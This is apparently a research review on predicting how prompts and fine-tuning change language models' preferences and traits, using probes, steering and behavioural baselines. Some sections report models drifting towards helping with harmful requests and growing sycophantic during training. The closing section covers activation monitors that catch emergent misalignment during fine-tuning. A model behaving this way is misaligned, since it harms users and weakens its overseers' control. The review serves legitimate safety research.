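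The success rate expected by chance can also be hard to calculate. In a later experiment there were two candidates, and the correct one switched between the two networks in a pair. Independent random guesses would get both networks right a quarter of the time, but a probe that always switches its answer gets both right half the time, even with no information about which candidate is correct.

In follow-up tests, the probe could not reliably identify even points that the prompt named outright. The probe was therefore inadequate, and its score of 0.020 does not show that the activations lacked the information. An improved version found the target in about 69% of pairs. However, only two points were possible at that step, one on each route, and Sion reached 82% by identifying the point on the chosen route and naming the other. A forced choice between two political positions has the same weakness,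 because a probe that detects the chosen side also identifies the rejected one.

Sion then redesigned the networks so that elimination would not work. The new probe passed its preliminary test, identifying a point on the chosen route with 89% accuracy. But it identified how the rejected route continued only 52% of the time, which could easily be chance, since guessing would give 50%. These experiments show that a researcher needs to know what a simple predictor can recover before interpreting a probe's score. They don't show that probes would fail on opinions, because they only tested routes through artificial networks.

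### What a fair comparison needs

The probe and the behavioural measure should use the same number of queries. Otherwise the comparison favours the one that uses more, as when a probe averaged over twenty wordings is compared with a single forced choice. In the physics study, the main probe averaged activations over four versions of each problem, while one of the behavioural checks compared the outputs for only two. The extra versions probably mattered little, since a probe that used a single version scored 0.747.

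A fair comparison also gives the baseline the same labelled examples as the probe. Mishra and colleagues trained the entropy baseline on the same labels as the probe, and it nearly matched the probe. A language model that judged the same problems without any training examples scored 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, so it would have been a very easy baseline to beat.

The text baseline should use exactly the text the model had processed when the researcher recorded the activation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes such a comparison for predicting events in stories. Its two text predictors stop at the same character position as the activations and use the same stories, targets and fitting procedure. The probe has to beat both predictors, which use different numerical summaries of the story.

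A text baseline can show that a probe with high accuracy adds little to the prompt text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe detected whether a question fell after a cutoff date with 98.2% accuracy. Text features alone reached about 95%, because the year was usually clear from the question.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the baseline should also include that reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, finds that probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the reasoning and by much more after it. But the classifier used only the original input, so some of the later advantage may have come from the words in the model's reasoning.

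Retraining a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score by chance. Mishra and colleagues tested their probe on whole areas of physics that it had not been trained on, and it scored 0.750, almost as high as in the main result. But shuffled labels produced comparable scores often enough that the result was not significant (p = 0.368), so the researchers could not conclude that the probe worked on new areas.

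Researchers use random directions to test whether a result depends on the particular direction or component they selected. Robbani found that the distances between groups in the output of certain attention heads resembled the real differences in those groups' opinions. Each head's output has 128 numbers, while the residual stream has 4,096, so the smaller size alone might have helped. Random 128-number summaries of the residual stream scored about the same as the full residual stream and, for most kinds of group, well below the best attention heads, so the smaller size did not explain the result. This control does not test whether the model's own answers would have done just as well, so it cannot replace the other baselines.

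Researchers should choose layers and attention heads on data separate from the data used for the final score, because a search over a whole model will almost always find a good result somewhere by chance. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best of 1,024 attention heads could still reach correlations of 0.34 to 0.46. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 when the head was chosen on separate data. The physics study reported the best of 28 layers without correcting for the search, and its probe scored only 0.033 higher than the entropy baseline.

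## Predicting how prompts will shift choices

A new prompt can change what a model chooses without changing any of its parameters. If a probe measures how much the model favours each option, its readings should move with the choices when the prompt changes. Gilg and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They were studying how models represent preferences, so applying their results to prediction takes some care.

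### From pairwise choices to a probe

The researchers drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the model's choices between pairs of tasks, they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model picks each half the time. A lead of one unit raises the favoured task's share to 84%.

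They then gave the model each task on its own, recorded the activation x at the end of the prompt, and fitted a probe by ridge regression. This method chooses the direction w and constant b that minimise

Σ(μ_i − w·x_i − b)² + α|w|².

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could have matched all 4,000 training utilities exactly by chance, because each of Gemma's activation vectors has 5,376 numbers. The researchers used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and the last 1,000 to test the probe.

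On the test tasks, the readings correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a model that summarises a text as a vector. This probe did worse than the main probes in both tests, by a wider margin on unseen topics, so the main probes had learned more than which topics the model prefers.

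Some of what the probes learned may not be preference, though. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, also describes a probe trained on a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. On unseen topics, this probe still predicted the assistant's utilities at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the probe trained on the finished model.

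### Instructions that change what the model likes

The next test used instructions about eight subjects, such as cheese, cats and rainy weather. For each subject, one instruction made the model like it ("you adore cheese") and another made the model dislike it. The shifts in the probe's readings and in the model's choices had a correlation of about 0.95 only for tasks about the instruction's subject. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.65, according to the earlier report.

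The 0.95 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the instructions came in opposite pairs. Suppose liking instructions raised the chance of choosing a targeted task by 30 percentage points on average, disliking instructions lowered it by 30, and individual tasks varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who knew only whether the instruction said "adore" or "hate" could then predict the shifts with a correlation of 30/√(30² + 10²) ≈ 0.95.

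Two harder versions paired a liked subject with a disliked kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese, and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was to play, then used the probe to identify which of 50 tasks the change had favoured most. The probe ranked the intended task first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. This shows that the probe responds to small details in a prompt, but a person who compared the two biographies would usually have named the same task.

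The best evidence comes from the model's whole ranking of tasks. In the earlier report, the researchers measured all the pairwise choices again under the new instructions and fitted new utilities. These correlated at only 0.11 with the utilities fitted without instructions, so the old preferences barely predicted the new ones. The probe's predictions, based on activations recorded with the instructions in place, had a correlation of 0.63 with the new utilities.

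### The evil persona and the limits of transfer

Gilg and colleagues also had the model play whole characters. The most extreme was an evil persona who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that complied with each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. The harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one when Gemma was the default Assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

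The text encoder's probe did not flip on the same conversations, persona included. The difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. The encoder does respond to instructions, since its ratings of true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. The probe on Gemma's activations therefore seems to use something about the persona's values that the encoder's summary lacks.

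However, the sign flipped only when the researchers took the reading after a harmful or harmless reply was already in the conversation, and in Qwen it did not flip even then. At the end of the user's request, before any reply, the difference moved towards zero but kept its original sign in both models. A forecaster who took the reading at that point would have concluded that the evil persona still slightly preferred harmless tasks.

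Political statements gave the opposite pattern. The researchers turned opinion-poll questions into first-person claims and told each model to be a Democrat or a Republican. Qwen's readings switched sides between the two prompts. Gemma's readings separated the two parties' claims widely under the Democratic prompt and hardly at all under the Republican one.

The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, but a probe trained only on the Assistant's choices predicted the evil persona's utilities at +0.243 when it read activations recorded under that persona. If the probe had only learned what the Assistant likes, it should have predicted them no better than the Assistant's own preferences did. Across the seven personas tested, a probe trained on one persona always predicted another's choices better than the first persona's preferences did.

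However, a correlation of 0.243 explains only 6% of the variation, and its sign may not be stable. In the earlier report, the probe's predictions for the same character had a correlation of −0.16 with that character's choices. The two versions used different sets of tasks and took the activations from slightly different places.

Probes also carry over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. In the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

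The transfer depends on how the model acquired its persona. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, a probe trained on the Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's choices, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Transfer did work for eleven milder characters that another team had trained into the small Llama-3.1-8B.

### Steering the choice

Steering along the probe's direction in layer 23 of 62 gave the researchers almost complete control over Gemma's choices, with a range of 1% to 99%. That range is somewhat optimistic because they chose the maximum steering strength after seeing the results, but random directions of the same size had no effect.

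The direction also worked under six personas, with an average range of about 5% to 95%. Adding it to a harmless task made the evil persona choose that task, which helps to rule out the explanation that the direction only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The result depends heavily on the layer steered and the model. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a probe from layer 31 and pairs of tasks that the model was already undecided between. Steering worked well only between layers 17 and 26, although probe readings were most accurate around layer 32. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering Qwen moved choices by about 6 percentage points in a trial with ten pairs, and much stronger steering did not reliably increase the effect.

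Gemma can also make choices without the direction. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, while removing random directions changed more of them. A prompt may therefore change the model's choices through other directions, even if the probe's reading changes at the same time. Steering shows that the direction can be used to change a choice, but not that prompts change choices through it.

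### The missing comparison with sampled choices

All the probe's successes with new prompts, including persona prompts, are concurrent readings, because the researchers recorded the activations with the new prompt already in place.

A concurrent reading can still save computation, because the probe needs only one pass through the model per task, while the original utilities required about 15 comparisons per task. But anyone who can record activations under the new prompt can also ask the model to choose under it. For 1,000 tasks, the probe's 1,000 passes could instead be used to compare pairs of tasks. This would give two comparisons per task, and the probabilities of "A" and "B" would show how strongly the model favoured one task over the other.

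Two comparisons would give a noisy ranking, which might or might not match the probe's 0.63. The baselines in these studies do not resolve this, because one used the text and the other used preferences from before the prompt changed. Both lack information about the model's behaviour under the new prompt, which the probe has at least indirectly. The experiments therefore show that the probe follows changes in preference, but not whether it adds predictive value beyond a few sampled choices.

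### Confidence before the model changes its mind

Before changing the prompt, behavioural researchers can measure the probability the model gives to its first answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how well this probability predicts a change of mind. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and converted the logits of the two answers into a confidence score. They then told each model that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had agreed, disagreed or given an answer that was blanked out. They had made up the other model, which let them control the advice.

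In the simplest condition, the prompt hid both the model's first answer and the advice. The less confident Gemma 3 12B had been, the more often it gave a different answer the second time, and a linear fit gave an R² of 0.93. Part of this relationship would appear even if nothing changed between the two tries, because the researchers sampled answers from the model's probabilities, and a nearly undecided model will often give different answers when sampled twice.

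When the advice contradicted Gemma, a straight line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.69, while an S-shaped curve reached 0.96. Gemma nearly always changed its answer when its confidence was below a certain level, and mostly kept it above that level.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for where this threshold should be. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and the adviser is right with probability q, then after contrary advice the first answer is correct with probability

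p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

This is above one half only when p is greater than q, so an ideal reasoner would keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy. Gemma kept its answer only when its confidence was far higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence an ideal reasoner needs to keep its answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
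|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than chance, yet its advice usually changed Gemma's answer when Gemma's confidence was 70%.

Confidence alone is not enough to predict whether a model will change its answer, because small features of the prompt shift the threshold for changing. Gemma changed its answer after contrary advice 85% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, but only 39% of the time when the prompt showed it. When the prompt showed the first answer and gave no advice, Gemma never changed it.

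Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before they gave any advice, so in that sense these are advance forecasts. But they fitted the curves to the same results the curves describe. They also averaged over groups of at least 50 trials, which removes much of the noise, so an R² of 0.96 for these averages does not mean that anyone could predict a single answer as well. They compared the S-shaped curve with other curves, not with a probe. The questions were factual, and a model that changes its answer about a city's latitude may not do so about rent caps.

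### Confidence during persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tracked models' confidence over a longer argument. They gave six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and whether a post is hateful. Each model then faced up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked the question again but left that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence later rounds.

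In one version, the models also rated their own confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had started at about 4.2 and fell from round to round until the change. Confidence stayed high if the model kept its answer. Answers that started with lower confidence were also more likely to change.

The starting rating could be used to forecast changes before persuasion begins, while the decline could give an early warning only once persuasion is under way. That is too late for most of the changes in the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, which made 82.5% of them in the first round. The study describes these patterns but doesn't test how accurately either would predict individual changes.

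Asking for the rating also changed the outcome. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models resisted persuasion less well on average when they had to state their confidence. The largest effects were on judgements of hateful posts, which are the closest of the three subjects to a contested opinion. Qwen 2.5-7B kept its answer on these posts 61% of the time without the ratings and 5% with them, under the basic persuasive messages. Answer probabilities avoid this problem because a researcher can read them without adding anything to the conversation.

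### Statements and actions in long conversations

Accurately predicting what a model will say may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a model's stated beliefs and behaviour before and after it read a large amount of text. To measure stated beliefs, they asked the model to choose between two positions. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task in which each available action implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant implies a position on veganism. The table shows the percentage of statements and actions that shifted.

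| Activity between the measurements | GPT-5, statements | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, statements | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debating another model | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Being persuaded by another model | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading long political texts | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Researching a topic online | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

After a debate, GPT-5's statements had shifted more than its actions, while Claude's actions had shifted more than its statements. Using the change in statements to estimate the change in actions would have given an overestimate for GPT-5 and an underestimate for Claude. In persuasion lasting up to ten rounds, most of the change in statements came early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Checking a model's stated views after two rounds could therefore miss much of the later change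 in its actions.

The upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable, because the debates and persuasion used moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research used political questions. The smaller figures may also be partly due to chance, since a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

Geng and colleagues left the models' internal representations to future work. If one representation underlies both measures, a probe might detect a change after two rounds that would not appear in the model's actions until the tenth. If models instead have several stances, a probe trained on statements would miss that change too.

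### Which answers repetition can change

Two studies have tried to calculate in advance where a model's answer should change. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, considered a prompt that asks a question and then repeats the same assertion, such as a wrong answer. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some answers do not change however many times the prompt repeats the assertion.

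This happens because attention forms a weighted average over the earlier tokens. Each repetition adds another copy of the same material to the average, and after enough copies, one more makes almost no difference. The activation h at the end of the prompt therefore approaches a limit. The proof assumes, among other things, an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding token positions.

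Whether the answer changes then depends on the sign of

g = (W_a − W_b)·h,

where W_a and W_b are the vectors the model uses to compute the logits of the asserted answer and the original one. If g is positive at the limit, repetition will eventually win. If it is negative, the original answer survives however often the assertion appears. An answer is contextually persuadable, in this sense, when repetition can overturn it.

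The researchers estimated the limit for six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With 1,000 repetitions, the sign of g predicted whether the answer had changed with an average accuracy of 86% when both answers were wrong and 80% when the original answer was right.

This is a concurrent reading, because they computed g from a run in which the assertion already appeared hundreds of times. At the last layer, g is the difference between two logits, so the run's output already showed which answer the model preferred. The estimate would have been a forecast if they had computed it from the question alone or from a few repetitions of the assertion.

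The accuracy figures are also weaker than they seem. Alongside accuracy, Hu and colleagues report the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly predicting that an answer will stay the same. If a method never made a correct prediction of that kind, its F1 score would be

2 × accuracy / (1 + accuracy).

For Apollo-1-4B, an accuracy of 90.7% would give an F1 score of 95.1% under the formula, which is exactly the score in the study for cases in which both answers were wrong. Four of the other five models also come very close to the formula. In these cases, almost all the correct predictions were that the answer would change, so a rule that always predicted a change would have been about as accurate. The study compared the predictions with the models' actual outputs, and that comparison cannot reveal this problem.

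### Adding up examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used a formula with four adjustable numbers. They gave models up to 128 examples of a character answering questions such as whether it would do anything to get what it wants. They chose characters whose answers a chatbot would not normally give, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist, because examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that training has suppressed. At the same time, they steered the models towards or away from the character.

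Their idea is that the model holds some degree of belief that it should answer as the character. Examples are evidence for that belief, while steering changes how plausible it was at the start. On Bayes' rule, the two should add up when belief is expressed as log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with neither. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The model becomes more likely than not to answer as the character when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

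N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of a = 1, b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the change comes at 3² = 9 examples without steering. Steering towards the character with strength 1 moves it to 2² = 4 examples, and steering away with the same strength moves it to 4² = 16.

The formula also explains how a model can seem stable shortly before it changes. If its log odds rise from −5 to −3, the chance of an answer in character grows from 0.7% to 4.7%, and a researcher who samples ten answers will probably see no difference. Two more rises of the same size take the chance to 27% and then 73%. Measuring answer probabilities directly would reveal the early rise.

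In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and its predictions of N* at 0.97. The 70-billion-parameter version gave a similar result. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. But they had fitted it to the same model's answers at many other strengths, often only 0.1 apart, and over the same numbers of examples, so the predictions were mostly interpolations between known results.

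The correlations measure how closely the formula matches the model's observed behaviour, but they do not compare the formula with another method. Averaging the results at the two neighbouring strengths, for example, might do nearly as well. A harder test would be to fit the formula to prompts with up to eight examples and use it to predict the model's behaviour on prompts with 64.

Such a forecast would be mainly behavioural, since all four numbers come from the model's answer probabilities. With no steering, the term am disappears and the formula can be used without access to activations. It predicts averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it gives the rate at which a model will adopt the character, not the outcome of a particular conversation. It also holds only for moderate steering, because at high strengths the answers drifted back towards an even split between yes and no, however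 many examples the prompt contained.

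## Predicting how fine-tuning will shift behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can change how the model responds to any later prompt. A researcher can test a new prompt in seconds but needs a whole training run to see the effects of fine-tuning, so a forecast is more useful for fine-tuning than for prompting. It is also harder to make, because nobody can record the new activations or sample the new answers until training has begun.

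Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Most studies of fine-tuning's side effects measure broad traits, such as sycophancy or power-seeking, and few measure stances on contested questions.

### Spillover among 24 traits

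Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, including agreeableness, willingness to take risks and the tendency to claim sentience. They tried to increase each trait in four ways: a system prompt that asked for it, eight example answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded it. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model. They ran each combination once and excluded the 24 of 240 runs that barely changed the trait they targeted.

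A language model scored the answers to at least 100 questions per trait on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score s to log odds,

logit((s + 0.5)/101),

then averaged over the questions and divided by the standard deviation. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = (level of B after eliciting A) − (level of B before).

The conversion gives much more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 100 counts nearly eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 60, so the results depend partly on how the judge scores extreme answers. In a typical run, the average spillover was about a quarter of the change in the targeted trait.

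The researchers then tested several ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning, judging each by its rank correlation across all pairs of different traits.

| Basis of the forecast | What it requires | Correlation with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | Training other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for trait A | Prompting the same model | 0.58 |
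| Average drift | Fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on trait A | Training the same model another way | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | Descriptions of the experiment and traits | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | Training the same model on no particular trait | 0.34 |
| The model's predictions about itself | Questioning the same model | About 0.24 |
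| The effect of trait B on trait A | Fine-tuning the same model on trait B | 0.18 |

Only the system prompt, Claude's predictions and the models' own predictions require no training. Of these, the system prompt did best by a wide margin, so observing a model's behaviour under an instruction was more informative than asking a model to reason about the outcome. The comparison is inexact because the system prompt's 0.58 comes from two models rather than three, since the third is a base model and has no system prompt.

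Example answers in the prompt were a much less stable predictor. Their effects correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.67 in the base version of Qwen but only 0.16 in the instruction-tuned version, where the examples often failed to raise the targeted trait.

Claude could read the definitions, test questions and scoring rules for every trait, but not the results. In one condition, the researchers told it to assume that traits go together in models as they do in people, and its predictions scored 0.32. Some of the errors were large. Contrary to what we would expect from human psychology, training a model to be cooperative made it less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests, the latter by 0.84 on the study's scale.

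The effect of B on A predicted the effect of A on B poorly in supervised fine-tuning (0.18) but fairly well in reinforcement learning (0.56). A forecast that works for one training method may therefore fail for another, even when the model and the trait stay the same.

### Drift as a baseline

Some traits change whatever the training is for. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and they forecast it with

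Ŝ(A → B) = the mean of S(A′ → B) over all traits A′ other than A and B.

This method forecasts how training for honesty will affect claims of sentience, for example, by averaging the changes in those claims after training for every other trait, without using any information about honesty. Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards claiming sentience (+0.72) and helping with harmful requests (+0.56), and away from caring about the user (−0.99).

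Drift is a hard baseline to beat because a forecast can score well just by capturing which traits change easily. The system prompt scored no higher than drift, so its score of 0.58 might reflect the same general tendencies and depend little on which trait was trained. Subtracting each trait's average change from both the forecasts and the results, then correlating what remains, could test this. Hunter and colleagues do not report this test for their forecasts.

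Combining the two forecasts would also show whether they contain different information. If their correlation with each other were 0.8, then by the formula for combining two measures, they would together explain about 37% of the variation in ranks, compared with 34% for either alone. If it were 0.2, they would explain about 56%. The study does not give this correlation, so adding the system prompt forecast to the drift forecast could improve the prediction by almost nothing or by a great deal.

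*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which studied steering rather than fine-tuning, found a similar baseline hard to beat. Ranking traits by their average change identified the largest side effects better than the study's own forecaster did. But among the tenth of side effects that the forecaster predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the trait would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A measure can therefore be worse than the drift baseline at predicting the size of an effect and still help predict its direction.

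Measuring drift takes many training runs on the same model. Estimating it from neutral training data, which the researchers wrote to elicit no trait in particular, takes less compute, but the resulting forecast scored only 0.34. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one, and still at 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning may partly undo the character that earlier training gave the model. If so, a developer could estimate drift without any training by giving the same questionnaire to the base model. However, this result comes from one model and describes drift that the researchers had already measured.

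The source of the training data also matters. In an experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was strongest when Qwen3-8B was the writer (0.90), lower with GPT-4.1 mini (0.71), and no better than chance with Nemotron (0.38). A developer can measure the writer's traits before training, so they might help forecast the shift. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Llama's change and its initial difference from the writer are both calculated by subtracting the same measurement of Llama's original traits. Any error in that measurement would push both values in the same direction.

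### Initial probability and instability

A simpler behavioural measurement is how likely the model already is to show a trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how a model can pick up another model's preference for an animal from training data that never mentions the animal. Throughout the training of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they measured the probability that each model would name a given animal in reply to 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

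As a control, they also trained the models on answers from a teacher with no special preference. The probabilities still changed. Some rose, some fell, and some rose and then fell back. The higher an animal's probability was before training, the larger its standard deviation was during training. The correlation was 0.83 across 40 cases when the training data was mathematical reasoning, and 0.87 across 60 cases when it was lists of numbers.

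The initial probability thus predicts how much a preference will fluctuate, but not in which direction it will move. The fluctuations were small. According to the fitted slopes for the mathematics training, an animal with an initial probability of 20% would vary by about 1.5 percentage points more than one that started near zero. In the training on numbers, the difference would be 0.3 points.

Part of the relationship follows from the way probabilities work. If training changes an answer's log odds by a small amount Δz, its probability p changes by about

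Δp = p(1 − p)Δz.

A change of 0.1 in the log odds moves a probability of 1% by 0.1 percentage points and a probability of 20% by 1.6 points. Training that disturbed the log odds of every animal equally would therefore also produce a strong correlation. The formula gives the largest changes at p = 0.5, which suggests that a model's near-even choices on contested questions are the most likely to move in training. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test any such choices.

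Initial probability may predict behaviour less well when training installs a preference. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave models a preference for an animal or an emotion and asked them to continue lists of numbers or symbols. When the researchers blocked the characters needed for the lists, the models often wrote the name of the preferred animal or emotion instead. Names to which a neutral model already gave higher probability leaked more often. The median rank correlations between initial probability and leakage for the two models were 0.57 and 0.72 when a prompt had given the model its preference, but only 0.33 and 0.32 when fine-tuning had done so.

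### How reward can change an untargeted trait

In reinforcement learning, the change in a trait can be written as an exact equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow it from evolutionary biology, where it is called the Price equation. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

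ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs],

where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the model's answers before the step, and Δs is the change in the score of the same answer. If the text alone determines the score, Δs is zero and only the covariance matters.

Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, two flattering and two not. A training step multiplies the probabilities of the flattering answers by 1.2 and 1.0, and those of the others by 0.8 and 1.0. If flattering answers score 1 and the others 0, the covariance between score and multiplier is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, so flattery rises from 50% to 55% of answers. This could happen even if the reward depended only on accuracy, provided that the more accurate answers also tended to be the flattering ones.

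To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then measured how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes over 100 training steps. But because the equation is true by definition, this match shows only that they had sampled enough answers. They also needed the updated model to calculate ω, so the method measures a shift that has already happened.

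In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that correlated positively with the rewarded quality rose during training, and traits that correlated negatively with it fell. This suggests that a developer could predict how training will shift a trait by sampling answers beforehand, scoring each for reward and for the trait, and checking whether the two scores correlate.

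The equation also shows why activation-based traits are harder to follow. Training can change the activations that a given answer produces, which makes Δs nonzero. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers above the one they measured, but ordinary training usually changes the lower layers too.

### How training moves activations

Drift appears in activations as well as in behaviour. In another experiment on an earlier version of their dataset, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits. For each trait, they averaged the shift in the model's activations over 50 neutral prompts. A single shared axis accounted for about half the length of each shift, and the cosine similarity was positive for all 276 pairs of shifts, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

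Some of the traits were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, but their activation shifts did not point in opposite directions. Even after the researchers removed the shared axis, these pairs were no more opposed than random pairs. This may be because neutral prompts give a model little occasion to show either trait. Still, the behavioural opposites could not have been identified from these shifts, which were also available only after training.

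Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) to solve mathematics or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then tested 15 other aspects of behaviour, including refusals, sycophancy and whether the models kept the same stance when a question was reworded. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5.

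The activations showed a similar contrast. For each of seven concepts, the researchers measured the distance between the average activation for examples that showed the concept and the average for examples that did not. They then divided the distance after training by the distance before. Supervised fine-tuning pushed this ratio below 1 for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, meaning the model separated the two groups of examples less sharply. Reinforcement learning left the ratios close to 1.

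This contrast may partly reflect how far each method moved the model. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times those of the reinforcement learning runs, which also included a small penalty for departing from the original model. When Elcock and colleagues added a strong penalty of this kind to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, the average change in behaviour fell from 4.7 to 2.3 points.

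Across the trained models and checkpoints, the absolute correlation between changes in a concept's distance and changes in the matching behaviour ranged from 0.57 (coordination with other AI systems) to 0.95 (power-seeking). The study does not state the number of checkpoints, but its confidence intervals imply about 20 per concept, so the weaker correlations are imprecise. The interval for coordination runs from 0.19 to 0.82. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because checkpoints from the same model resemble one another.

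The correlation was positive for five concepts and negative for sycophancy and power-seeking. The meaning of a shrinking distance therefore depends on the behaviour, and a developer would have to learn it for each one from earlier training runs. Some of the correlation could arise because supervised fine-tuning changed both measures a lot and reinforcement learning changed both a little. If so, the training method alone might predict a checkpoint's behaviour fairly well, but the study does not compare its distances with that simple predictor.

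The researchers measured all these distances after the models had changed, not before. They also found that during supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, moved away from their starting level and then partly returned, while the activations kept moving further from where they began. A behavioural test at the end of training would have missed much of this change, and someone relying on distance in the activations would have wrongly inferred that behaviour was still moving away from its original level.

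### Monitoring trait directions during training

Monitoring activations can also help detect problems during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before training four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence.

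Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. They also had another language model judge the model's answers to a standard set of questions, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the answers were misaligned. They used four training datasets to fit a statistical model that estimated the rate of misaligned answers from these movements. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on three new datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

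| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
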